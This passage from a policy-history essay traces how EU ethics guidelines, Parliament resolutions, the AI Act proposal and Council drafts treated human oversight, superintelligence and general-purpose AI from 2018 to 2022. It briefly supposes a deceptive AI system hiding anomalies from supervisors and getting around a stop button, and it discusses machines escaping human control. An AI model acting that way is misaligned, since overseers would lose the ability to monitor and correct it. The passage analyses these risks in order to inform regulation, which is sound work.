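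| Current AI | Domain-specific, with targets set by trained people | Same point |
| Status of the concerns | Can be identified, though speculative | Can be hypothesised |
| Probability and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm perhaps very high | High impact and uncertain developments; no mention of very low probability |
| Examples | Three, in the main text | In a footnote, with AGI, superintelligence and "transformative AI" (AI that would change society profoundly) among them |
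| Explanations of the examples | A footnote for each | Removed |
| Loss of human values | Possible even after careful design | Removed |
| Proposed response | Keep under consideration and invest in reducing uncertainty | Consider, and assess regularly |

A few of the changes arguably strengthened the text. "Regular assessments" are more definite than keeping something under consideration, and the final version drops the remark that the probability may be very low. It also mentions superintelligence, which section 5.5 had not. But the guidelines do not specify who should make the assessments or how often, and they omit the earlier request for investment. Without the old footnote 20, a reader would not know what an assessor should look for.

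According to the footnote that replaced the explanations, "some" think that AGI, artificial consciousness and the other examples could be long-term concerns, while "many others" consider them unrealistic. This wording suggests that the first group was a minority. It may have been, but the members adopted the text by consensus, and neither the footnote nor Smuha gives a count. The footnote also groups the examples together, which leaves out anyone who took AGI seriously but thought conscious machines far-fetched.

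Members of Parliament had weakened Delvaux's warning by deleting the consequences it described and moving superhuman AI into the long term. The expert group used another method and presented the danger as an opinion that some people hold and many reject. A later legislator could cite the footnote equally well as a reason to study the problem or to ignore it.

The final passage on longer-term concerns still begins with the statement that AI is domain-specific, which soon became outdated. Five years later, the AI Act included a chapter on models that can do many kinds of tasks.

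The group said more about everyday control. Under the draft's requirement on "Governance of AI Autonomy", a system needed more testing and stricter governance as it became more autonomous. In the final version, it needs more of both when humans can exercise less oversight. This is closer to the problem of losing control, since it covers systems that people may be unable to supervise well. But the rule still treats testing as a substitute for supervision, even though the system described in footnote 20 could change after its makers had tested it. The final checklist includes questions for developers of self-learning or autonomous systems about extra oversight and a stop button, similar to the kill switches in Delvaux's model licence.

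### Why the experts shortened the passage

The public consultation on the draft guidelines ran for about six weeks, closed on 1 February 2019 and drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Respondents largely agreed on some points. Several wanted guidance for cases in which ethical principles conflict, for example, and the group added a section on trade-offs. But they disagreed about whether to include concerns about AGI and artificial moral agents, and about how to describe them. Smuha calls this the "most blatant example" of division in the comments, but gives no numbers for either side. Respondents were also split on the draft's tone, which some found too negative about AI and others too optimistic.

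The members were just as divided. Smuha recalls that they argued about the ethical risks of AGI and artificial moral agents "until the last hour of the last meeting". Most accepted that long-term risks in general deserved assessment, but they disagreed about whether these particular technologies posed real risks, and some researchers doubted that anyone could ever build AGI. This largely matches the final text, where the general call for assessment stayed in the body and the disputed examples went into a footnote.

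Klöver and Fanta report that two opponents of the passage, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the concerns remained. The article does not quote either of them, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from one of them would be. If they made the threat, it would have mattered because both had co-authored the AI4People paper from which the draft took its five ethical principles, and a public departure would have embarrassed a group that worked by consensus.

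Klöver and Fanta also write that the section on long-term risks "disappeared completely". This is wrong, although they do quote the footnote that replaced its examples. According to the article, Metzinger thought the scenarios very unlikely but objected to ignoring them. His position was therefore close to that of a doubter who still favoured regular assessments. Both could have accepted the final paragraph, but Metzinger wanted the group to explain what might go wrong.

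Similar disagreements have continued outside the group. In a paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but argue that AGI and superintelligence receive "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing. Their objection is about priorities, and someone could share it without finding AGI unrealistic.

### The dispute over red lines

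Metzinger's best-known complaint was about a different cut, the removal of the term "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up these red lines. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger said industry members then pressed the group to remove the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines.

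Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports this account. She said that industry members had played down the risks of AI and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl, who led Digitaleurope, a lobbying association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, did not want to comment. The accounts of two named participants from different organisations are good evidence that industry pressure mattered, though both were on the losing side. The four practices stayed in the text as critical concerns, the label they already had in the December draft.

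Metzinger took the complaint to the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* includes extracts in which he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says they ignore long-term risks, but also calls them the best in the world on the subject. His broader charge was "ethics washing", the use of ethical debate to delay or replace binding law. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he asked universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry".

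Some others involved in the group judged the guidelines more kindly than Metzinger did. Andrea Renda, also a member, called them "extremely ambitious" in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence* (Forbes, 2019), because organisations would test the principles in practice. IBM Europe's chairman, Martin Jetter, told the technology news site Verdict that the guidelines reflected many principles the company had "been practicing for a long time". Metzinger might have taken this praise as a sign that the guidelines required little of industry. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which also had a member in the group, objected for a different reason. It argued that where existing law lagged behind technology, the experts relied on ethics and gave too little weight to human rights.

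Smuha's defence is more detailed. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so it made little sense to blame the experts for writing them, and many EU laws already applied to AI. Some choices also remained off limits, since under the final text developers should not proceed with a system in its existing form if it involves a conflict between principles that has no ethically acceptable solution. Because the group worked by consensus, no members could impose their views on the others. Every member signed, including Metzinger, and none wrote a dissent.

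The consensus rule is less reassuring than it sounds, because a minority can keep a sentence out fairly easily, though it would struggle to insert one, since the others may give way to save the document. The rule would have helped opponents of red lines and opponents of the discussion of AGI, even if neither group had a majority.

Industry was not necessarily behind both changes. According to Smuha, the divisions between members on the most controversial questions, including AGI, "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". The reported opponents of the long-term passage were academics, and one of the two people who drafted the red lines worked for a company. Metzinger's own article encourages readers to conflate the two losses. In an extract quoted in Olle Häggström's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Metzinger writes that the group had destroyed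 the substance on "long-term risks, concrete applications, and case studies". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had commented on the draft, worked with Metzinger late in the process on text that the group did not adopt, but he does not say what it was about.

The direct evidence of industry pressure concerns the red lines, while the evidence on AGI suggests that experts disagreed about what was realistic. Industry members may also have wanted the long-term passage shortened, which would be consistent with Pachl's remark that they minimised AI's risks.

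### The policy recommendations of June 2019

The group published its second document, its policy and investment recommendations, on 26 June 2019. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals on regulation. According to Smuha, the group asked the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns in the guidelines. It also wanted lawmakers to consider compulsory records, audits and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

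The examples Smuha gives for the request about critical concerns are all present uses, such as surveillance, citizen scoring and AI that does not identify itself as AI, and her summary mentions no proposal on AGI. Read literally, the request could still include self-improving AI, because the final guidelines list longer-term concerns under that heading. The recommendations gave lawmakers a fairly clear agenda for systems already in use, but for self-improving AGI the guidelines still offered only "regular assessments" and assigned nobody to make them.

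Metzinger was disappointed again in February 2020, when the Commission published a White Paper on AI, its next step towards legislation. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complain that the Commission wrote the White Paper without the group's direct input and that members had to read about it in the press. The Commission had also ignored their proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, and they conclude that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They criticise the White Paper for omitting autonomous weapons, but do not mention AGI or the risk that a self-improving system could lose its values.

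## Human oversight in the texts of 2020 to 2022

The White Paper that disappointed Metzinger and Coeckelbergh also marked the Commission's move from ethics guidelines to law. It appeared on 19 February 2020, set out options for binding rules and invited public comment. Parliament responded in October with a draft regulation, and the Commission formally proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In these texts, the general demand for human control of AI became a duty to supervise particular systems. A special committee of Parliament then examined AI more broadly, and its 2022 report discussed superintelligence again, mainly to play it down.

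### The White Paper's test for high risk

The Commission wanted to regulate the risky uses of AI and leave the rest mostly alone, so the White Paper proposed a two-part test. An application would be high-risk if it belonged to a sector where serious harm was likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and its use was also dangerous. Software that schedules hospital appointments would normally be exempt, because scheduling errors rarely hurt anyone. A few uses, including recruitment, would be high-risk in any sector.

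High-risk applications would need human oversight, and the White Paper gives four examples of what that could mean:

- A person reviews a decision before it takes effect, as when an office refuses someone social security benefits.
- The decision takes effect at once but a person can review it afterwards, as with a rejected credit card application.
- A person monitors the system as it runs and can switch it off, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
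- Designers build in limits beforehand, so that a driverless car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

The first three depend on somebody paying attention. The fourth would work even if events moved too fast for a person to step in, so it is the most relevant to advanced AI, although it still relies on the system staying within its limits.

The White Paper discusses the dangers of AI under the headings of fundamental rights, safety and liability, and AI that surpasses people fits under none of them. A companion report on safety and liability comes a little closer to the subject, warning that a self-learning product might make decisions its makers never intended and accepting that this raises questions about human control. The expert group's 2018 draft had included a similar concern about self-improving AI, but the companion report covers individual products,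 and its remedies are human oversight and a new risk assessment after important changes.

### Parliament's clause on regaining control

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which had also handled the robotics resolution, was meanwhile drafting its own rules for AI, with the Spanish socialist Ibán García del Blanco as rapporteur. The first paragraph of the draft covers all AI and calls for "the retrieval of human control at any time". The civil liberties organisation Statewatch quoted this paragraph when it publicised the text. An article of the draft regulation in the annex required that people be able to regain control, "including through the altering or halting of those technologies", when using them risked a breach of the regulation's ethical principles.

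"Regain" is an unusual word for an EU text on AI because it implies that people might lose control. Parliament's 2017 demand for control "at all times" included no fallback if control failed. García del Blanco's clause provides for that case. But it helps only if people can still recover control, and the stricter definitions of loss of control describe situations in which they no longer can.

Parltrack lists 1,489 amendments in the procedure, including amendments to other committees' opinions. Axel Voss, who in 2016 had proposed cutting the consequences from Delvaux's warning, tabled 152 of them. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*, he wanted to limit the clause to high-risk AI and to replace "at any time" with "when needed". The narrower scope had other support, since an amendment in Parltrack (2020) also inserts "high-risk" but keeps "at any time".

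The committee accepted both changes. Paragraph 11 of the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) asks for control of high-risk AI "when needed". The second change matters less than it may seem to, because nobody knows in advance when they will need to take back control of a system. Its designers would have to keep the option open all the time anyway. But someone has to decide that the need has arisen, and that decision can be disputed. The draft regulation that Parliament eventually adopted requires full human oversight of high-risk technologies at any time. It also requires that people be able to regain full control when needed, by altering or halting the technology if necessary.

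Limiting the duty to high-risk AI was the more important change. It made the duty depend on a list, which the committee wanted to be "exhaustive and cumulative", so that a technology had to fall under both a risky sector and a risky use. This was close to the White Paper's test. Voss had proposed defining high-risk AI as AI that could cause harm "in a manner that is random and impossible to predict in advance". That would have focused the law on unpredictable systems, which are the hardest to control, but it might have exempted a hiring tool whose bias was predictable. The committee did not adopt this definition in its paragraph on high risk, which refers to injury or harm in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules.

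Two other passages in the committee's report concern control. In paragraph 11, the committee refers to the development of AI "including but not exclusively by human beings". Read literally, this covers AI built by other AI, the case that had troubled the expert group in 2018. In Recital A, however, the committee says that humans develop AI, and it does not explain the discrepancy. In paragraph 23, the committee accepts that it is "not always possible to explain" why a model has produced a particular result. Three years earlier, Parliament had insisted that it must always be possible to put an AI system's computations into a form people can understand. The new position was more realistic, but it weakened the case for relying on supervisors, because they have to judge when something is going wrong.

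Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The law firm Burges Salmon highlighted the resolution's demand that people disable a system's ability to learn and restore full human control if a function could be dangerous and seriously breach ethical principles. This is a modest safeguard against systems that change after testing. It works only if somebody notices the change in time and turning off the learning is enough.

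A few of Parliament's papers still mentioned superhuman AI. In April 2020 the Culture Committee was preparing its opinion on a separate report about AI and intellectual property. Parltrack's *4 Amendments of François-Xavier BELLAMY related to 2020/2015(INI)* (2020) contains a sentence stating that AI may surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, and that safeguards such as human control and verification of its decisions are "therefore" needed. Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Laurence FARRENG related to 2020/2015(INI)* (2020) contains the same sentence with one word added. The two members came from different political groups, so the sentence was probably already in the committee's draft opinion.

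The sentence connects two neighbouring recitals that the 2017 resolution had left unconnected, one on superhuman AI and the other on human control of automated decisions. The word "therefore" presents ordinary oversight as the answer to superhuman AI. This is odd, because human checks become less useful the further a system exceeds human ability. A person can check that a chess program's moves are legal, but in most positions cannot judge how good they are.

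Parliament returned to the subject of human control over AI in January 2021, in a resolution on military and civilian uses of the technology. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that members wanted people to be able to "correct or disable" AI if it behaved in unforeseen ways. The trigger for intervention was therefore unexpected behaviour rather than a listed sector or use. This principle would have been useful for general AI systems, but the Commission based its proposal on a different one.

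### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission built the AI Act on the EU's product safety laws, which cover goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under these laws, manufacturers assess a product against legal requirements before selling it, and authorities check products on the market. The Commission chose this model partly because of its legal powers, as the Act's main legal basis was Article 114 of the EU treaty, which concerns the internal market. The purpose given in Recital 1 of the proposal is to improve "the functioning of the internal market", with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (reprinted in European Parliament, 2023).

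The case for common legislation was also economic. In *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, a study for Parliament's research service, Evas (2020) argued that common legislation could strengthen the internal market and give the EU a first-mover advantage in AI ethics. A law with these aims needs rules that companies can follow and inspectors can check.

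The proposal bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities, and requires some systems, such as chatbots, to reveal that they are AI. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. Working out whether a system is one of them, and what follows, takes four steps:

1. **Find the intended purpose.** This is the use that the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.
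2. **Compare it with the lists.** A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and critical infrastructure.
3. **Apply the requirements.** The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, document the system and make it accurate and secure.
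4. **Design for oversight.** Under Article 14, people must be able to supervise the system effectively while it is in use.

The second step departs from the White Paper by dropping the requirement that software belong to a risky sector. A listed use, such as hiring, is enough. The Commission could also add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. None of those areas was defined by general ability, so the Commission could not have used this power to cover a model simply because it was very capable.

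Article 14 lists what supervisors must be able to do, as appropriate to the circumstances. They must be able to fully understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its decisions, and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

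The Commission's version was far more detailed than anything in the ethics guidelines or Parliament's draft. It was also the first version with penalties. A company whose system failed to comply could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. But Parliament had asked that people regain control, and the Commission asked only for features that would normally produce that result. Features are easier to inspect, but a stop button can pass inspection and still fail to restore control, for instance if the system has already sent instructions to other machines.

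The proposal also covers systems that keep learning after their release. If a high-risk system changes substantially, the provider must assess it again, unless the provider planned the changes and documented them in the first assessment. In principle, this keeps the assessment accurate while the system is in use. But the provider has to notice a change before reassessing the system, and the rule applies only to systems that were already high-risk.

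Even the proposal's definition of AI implies a degree of human control, because it describes an AI system as software that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This suited the systems of 2021 well enough, but a lawyer might have struggled to apply it to a system that had developed its own objectives, the kind that most worries people who fear active loss of control.

### A hiring tool and a general model

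Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applications. The software is high-risk because the provider has advertised it for recruitment, which Annex III lists. Before selling it, the provider must test it, document it and give the chain's recruiters a way to inspect and change the rankings. A recruiter then notices that the software marks down applicants who have taken several years off work, many of them parents. Article 14 works well here because the recruiter can disregard the ranking, stop using the tool and tell the provider.

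A large number of applications can weaken this oversight. If 10,000 people apply and a recruiter spends 30 seconds on each application, a full review takes about 83 hours, which removes most of the reason for buying the software. The chain will probably review a sample, or only the applicants near the top. Article 14 lets recruiters override the tool but does not require them to review the applications. Even so, the chain is using a defined system for a defined decision, and an identifiable person can reverse that decision.

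Now suppose another company offers a general language model. OpenAI had been selling access to one, GPT-3, since 2020, and customers could use it to write advertisements, summarise contracts, answer questions or produce simple computer code. If the provider names no specific purpose, there is no purpose to compare with the lists in the first step of the test, and the model is not high-risk. The provider then has no duty under Article 14 to make sure people can monitor or stop the model. Nor must it consider foreseeable misuse, because that requirement also applies only to high-risk systems.

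If the supermarket's software supplier builds its hiring tool on this model, the supplier becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties. It may be unable to fulfil them, because it did not choose the data that trained the model, cannot examine how the model works and may learn of changes only when the rankings shift. The supplier can switch off its own tool, but the model will keep running for everyone else.

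The test therefore attaches heavy duties to a narrow tool with limited abilities and almost none to the far more capable model underneath. Even a version of that model that outperformed people at most intellectual tasks would be classified the same way, as long as its provider did not intend it for a listed use. The developer could also use such a model internally, perhaps to help design its successor, without giving it a listed purpose or putting it on sale.

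There were good reasons to regulate AI by its purpose. The same model can be harmless when it writes birthday poems and dangerous when it advises a judge, and a rule based on the model alone would treat both uses alike. Companies also already declare purposes, and lawyers know how to interpret them. The method works when a system's risks come mainly from the job it is given, but it does not address risks that come from the system's abilities, whatever its job. Governments in the Council soon began to discuss whether general-purpose AI needed rules of its own.

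### How much control a supervisor has

Article 14 could look like progress to anyone who shared Delvaux's concern of 2016. It didn't depend on a forecast. The expert group had argued until its last meeting about whether AGI was realistic, but people could agree that a recruiter should be able to overrule a program without settling that question. The article also gave inspectors something to check, and it addressed passive loss of control by requiring supervisors to guard against over-reliance.

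Some of the benefits might carry over to more advanced AI. A developer trying to control a highly capable system would want to monitor it, detect odd behaviour, interrupt it and undo its actions, much as Article 14 requires. Companies that had built these features into thousands of ordinary products would have engineers who knew how to build them, and regulators would have seen many attempts fail.

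The first argument against relying on human supervisors is that people stop paying attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and that the operator had been looking at a phone. It also found that Uber had done too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent. The supervisor had a clear means of stopping the car, and the car had no tendency to resist. Oversight failed because watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, and a legal duty to remain aware of this problem doesn't make it easier to pay attention.

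Active loss of control is a more serious problem, because a deceptive system might hide the anomalies that supervisors are supposed to watch for under Article 14, and might find ways around the stop button. A person supervising one system would also struggle to notice dangers that arise during training, before anyone uses the system, or from interactions among many systems that each behave normally.

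Distraction and over-reliance are reasons to strengthen oversight with better training, shorter shifts or automatic limits like the White Paper's fourth example. Active loss of control requires different rules, such as tests of a model's abilities before release or conditions on how developers train it. Neither problem is a reason to abandon Article 14, which remains useful for hiring tools and most other products. The proposal's more serious weakness was its classification of systems, under which general models would not have had to meet Article 14's standard, although they are the systems most likely to develop into something people could not control.

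### Superintelligence in the special committee's report

In September 2020 Parliament set up a special committee on AI in a digital age to study the technology's effects on society as a whole. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired it, and Voss was the rapporteur. Because the committee had a broad subject and no legislation to negotiate, it could discuss distant risks more freely than the drafters of a product safety law.

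In paragraph 13 of the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, dated 2 November 2021, Voss wrote that many fears about AI rest on hypothetical concepts such as general AI, superintelligence and "singularity", a supposed point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow. In theory, these might take power away from people and lead to machines that "could even break free from human control", but there were "significant doubts" about whether such AI was possible. In 2016 Voss had wanted Parliament to drop its mention of the threat to human control, which his 2021 draft described but dismissed.

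To support this dismissal, paragraph 12 of the draft says that current AI can only perform tasks in narrow niches "such as chess or facial recognition". By then, GPT-3 had been on sale for more than a year and did many things its developers had never specifically trained it to do. Paragraph 8 adds that lawmakers do not need to rewrite their laws completely "to prevent intelligent machines from taking over".

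Delvaux's draft had been concerned with the survival of the human species, but Voss reserved the language of survival for economic competition. Voss's draft warns of "existential threats to our democracy and prosperity", calls the global technology race "a fight for survival for the EU" and says that Europe could become a "digital colony" of China, the United States and other states.

Members proposed four different changes to paragraph 13, which the European Parliament's list of amendments prints without reasons.

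| Version | How far AI might go | Escape from human control | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss's draft, November 2021 | Power could shift from humans to AI | Yes, "in theory" | None |
| Amendment 145: The Left | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Amendment 146: Voss and 16 colleagues | AI superior to humans in every field | Deleted | Research, monitoring and precautionary measures |
| Amendment 147: Boeselager, for the Greens | As in the draft | Kept | None, but notes that AI already causes discrimination |
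| Amendment 148: Benifei and eight other socialists | AI might replace human intellectual abilities in a wide range of tasks | Deleted | Lawmakers to take the risks of AI decisions seriously |
| Final paragraph 16, 2022 | AI could outperform humans "in many areas" | Deleted | Lawmakers to address current risks such as discrimination |

Voss's amendment is the most surprising because it calls the idea of machines endangering humanity improbable and removes the phrase about breaking free, but still concludes that it would be prudent to invest in research, monitoring and precautions. The expert group had reasoned in roughly the same way in 2018. If the committee had accepted Voss's proposal, Parliament would have asked for specific work on superintelligence for the first time.

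The socialists' amendments were better informed about the technology. In amendment 148, nine members ruled out AGI in the near future but reported that several experts thought modest improvements to existing methods, given more data and computing power, might be enough to replace human intellectual abilities across many tasks. This is a fair summary of the case for scaling, the strategy behind GPT-3 and its successors. In amendment 144, the same members pointed out that leading research institutions were now aiming for multi-purpose systems, which pose different risks from narrow ones. They cited a Stanford report on "foundation models", broadly trained models that developers adapt to many uses. The nine included García del Blanco, whose ethics report had relied on lists of sectors and uses, and Brando Benifei, an Italian member who would help lead Parliament's work on the AI Act.

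Another of their amendments, number 149, described passive loss of control. Because AI is so often accurate, people may trust it more than their own judgement even when it is wrong. The members wrote that experiments had shown an AI system could acquire more autonomy this way than its designers had planned, while its users lost the chance to develop their own skills. They concluded that human control was essential. This was a better reason for oversight than most EU texts had offered, because it explained how people could lose control without any machine seeking it.

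The committee's final text draws on several of these proposals. Paragraph 16 of the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) still says that many fears rest on hypothetical concepts, including superintelligence, and that AI might outperform humans. Like Voss's amendment, it omits the phrase about escaping human control. The paragraph then turns to "racial and sex discrimination", the examples in the Greens' amendment, and to the risks of AI decisions, which the socialists had raised. It leaves out Voss's precautions and the point about scaling. In a small concession, it no longer calls the doubts about whether superintelligence is possible "significant".

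As in 2017, the text kept its reference to superhuman AI but lost its mention of the threat to human control. This time, some of the pressure came from the left, whose members seem to have worried that talk of superintelligence would distract from harms people were already suffering. The final text presents the two concerns as alternatives, although a legislature can ban discriminatory software and fund research on loss of control in the same year.

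Elsewhere the committee strengthened its language on oversight. Liberal members, including Tudorache, had asked for full human control of high-risk AI. In paragraph 19, the committee says that full human oversight and regulation are necessary where AI poses high risks to fundamental rights "in a particular use case", now or in future, and calls for flexible, future-proof rules. But this still ties oversight to a particular use, as the Commission's proposal did, and paragraph 15 repeats that AI can only solve clearly defined tasks in domain-specific niches. The committee did not include the socialists' warning about multi-purpose systems in paragraph 15, where it would have contradicted that claim.

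The dispute over superintelligence was a minor part of the rewriting. Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that progressive groups had mainly objected to the draft's emphasis on international competition, and that the committee approved the text in March only after "significant redrafting". The redrafting also removed the phrase "digital colony", though Voss used it again in the plenary debate, according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022). Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions (European Parliament, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*).

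Officials told Bertuzzi that nobody should exaggerate the report's connection with the AI Act, whose negotiations would be much tougher. They were probably right about the text, which was not binding. But Benifei and Tudorache were already Parliament's joint rapporteurs for the Act, and Benifei, at least, had put his name to a warning about general systems that the committee's account of AI left out. Nine days after the vote, Google's AI company DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

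## General-purpose AI in the Council's drafts, 2021 to 2022

On 13 May 2022, the French presidency of the Council sent national governments a draft article defining general-purpose AI, which no earlier version of the AI Act had defined. Governments had been discussing the idea since at least November 2021, so it was a coincidence that DeepMind had presented Gato on 12 May. The governments were trying to decide which company should be responsible for an AI system that has no single purpose. In the drafting, they gave almost no consideration to how capable such a system might become or whether it might surpass people.

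National governments take turns chairing the Council for six months at a time, and the chairing government, called the presidency, writes the compromise texts. Slovenia, France and Czechia held the presidency one after another while the Council prepared its position on the AI Act, and each rewrote the rules on general-purpose AI.

### Slovenia's exemption

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, which left the position of general models unclear. Slovenia's compromise text of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), drew on written comments from 18 governments. It defined "intended purpose" in Article 3(12) so that general models have none. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself make the system subject to the Act.

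Recital 70a describes these systems as "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, generating video, answering questions or translating. This was apparently the first definition of general-purpose AI in EU lawmaking, and it depends on how many things a system can do, regardless of how well it does them. A mediocre program that translates, captions pictures and answers questions would therefore qualify, while one that far outperformed every human chemist but did only chemistry would not.

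The supplier of the supermarket's hiring software would still have had all the duties. Under the recital, the model's developer should cooperate "as appropriate", but no article requires it. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* concludes that the text excluded all general-purpose systems from the law. That is a fair reading for a model sold on its own, but the hiring tool would still have been high-risk. Slovenia deliberately proposed leaving out general models, which the Commission may have done by accident.

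### France's duties for developers

The French presidency reversed the exemption. Article 3(1b) of the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that "is intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". The Slovenian presidency's draft had used "able" instead of "intended". Intent is an awkward test because developers often discover a model's abilities after training. Under the French wording, a company that trained a model for one job and then found that it could do many others might not legally have a general-purpose system, because it had not intended to make one.

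New Articles 4a to 4c set out the duties. If customers might use a general system for a high-risk purpose, or as part of a high-risk product, its developer would have to:

- manage risks and check the quality of the training data;
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
- give users information about the system;
- make the system accurate, robust and secure;
- help the companies that build high-risk products on it to comply.

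The rules for high-risk AI refer repeatedly to a system's intended purpose, so France's draft required developers to read those references as meaning any possible high-risk use. Developers would check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

The list of requirements omits Article 14, on human oversight, but includes the part of Article 13 under which providers describe their oversight measures. A developer might therefore have had to describe measures that it had no duty to build. The practical case for the omission is that Article 14 depends on somebody watching a system do a particular job, and the developer of a general model can't know who that will be. But only the developer can stop the model itself, rather than one product that uses it.

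Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from the duties, and so was any developer that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Neither exemption depended on what the model could do, so a company of 50 people could have released the most capable model in the world without any of these duties.

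### Czechia's postponement

In September 2022 the Czech presidency decided that the requirements should apply through an implementing act rather than directly. Its third compromise text, circulated by the Council of the EU, required the Commission to adopt this act, a detailed set of rules that a committee of national officials examines first. The stated reason was to adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems, taking account of technical feasibility and market changes. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that these provisions then stayed the same until ministers adopted them in December.

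The final version, the general approach, gives the Commission up to 18 months after the law enters into force to adopt the implementing act (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022).

| | Slovenia, November 2021 | France, May 2022 | Czechia, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Able to perform" general functions (recital 70a) | "Intended by the provider" to perform them (Article 3(1b)) | As in the French text |
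| Duties of the general system's developer | None; a recital asks for cooperation | Most requirements for high-risk AI, if high-risk use is possible | All requirements for high-risk AI, as adapted by the Commission |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies, as adapted by the Commission |
| Exemptions | The whole category | Smaller companies; developers that exclude high-risk uses | Similar, but large companies can't use small partners to avoid the rules |
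| Left for later | Nothing | Nothing essential | How every requirement would apply, and from when |

As written, the Czech text is the strictest of the three. Article 4b refers to the whole chapter of requirements for high-risk systems, so it restores the human oversight requirement (Article 14) that France had left out. But the Commission would "specify and adapt" each requirement through implementing acts, and it could have adapted Article 14 until little of it remained. The Council's cover note mentions only "certain requirements" and says governments would "keep the final say". Parliament cannot veto an implementing act, so its members would have had little influence over the rules for the most general systems.

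The delay was defensible, since detailed rules written in 2022 might have been out of date before they applied. It also let governments reach an agreement on general-purpose AI without deciding what its developers should do.

Ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, on 30 November, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators. They call Parliament's position of June 2023 the first draft "to fully take into account" the developments in general-purpose AI. They may be right about the substance, but general-purpose AI had already been a legal category in the drafts for a year when ChatGPT was released.

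### What outside groups asked for

Organisations that worry about catastrophic risks had been commenting on the proposal since the Commission's consultation in the summer of 2021. One was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, which studies threats to human survival. It published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, in which Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) welcomed the law but thought its eight high-risk areas were too few. They wanted the classification to adapt as the technology changed. A more flexible list might eventually have covered systems that people struggle to control, but it would still have classified systems by their uses.

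The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) in August of that year. According to a literature note on the paper, its first recommendation was that the law take account of the full range of AI's risks, including future ones. The example it gave was a present risk, GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence. By March 2022, general-purpose systems were the first of ten topics in the institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022).

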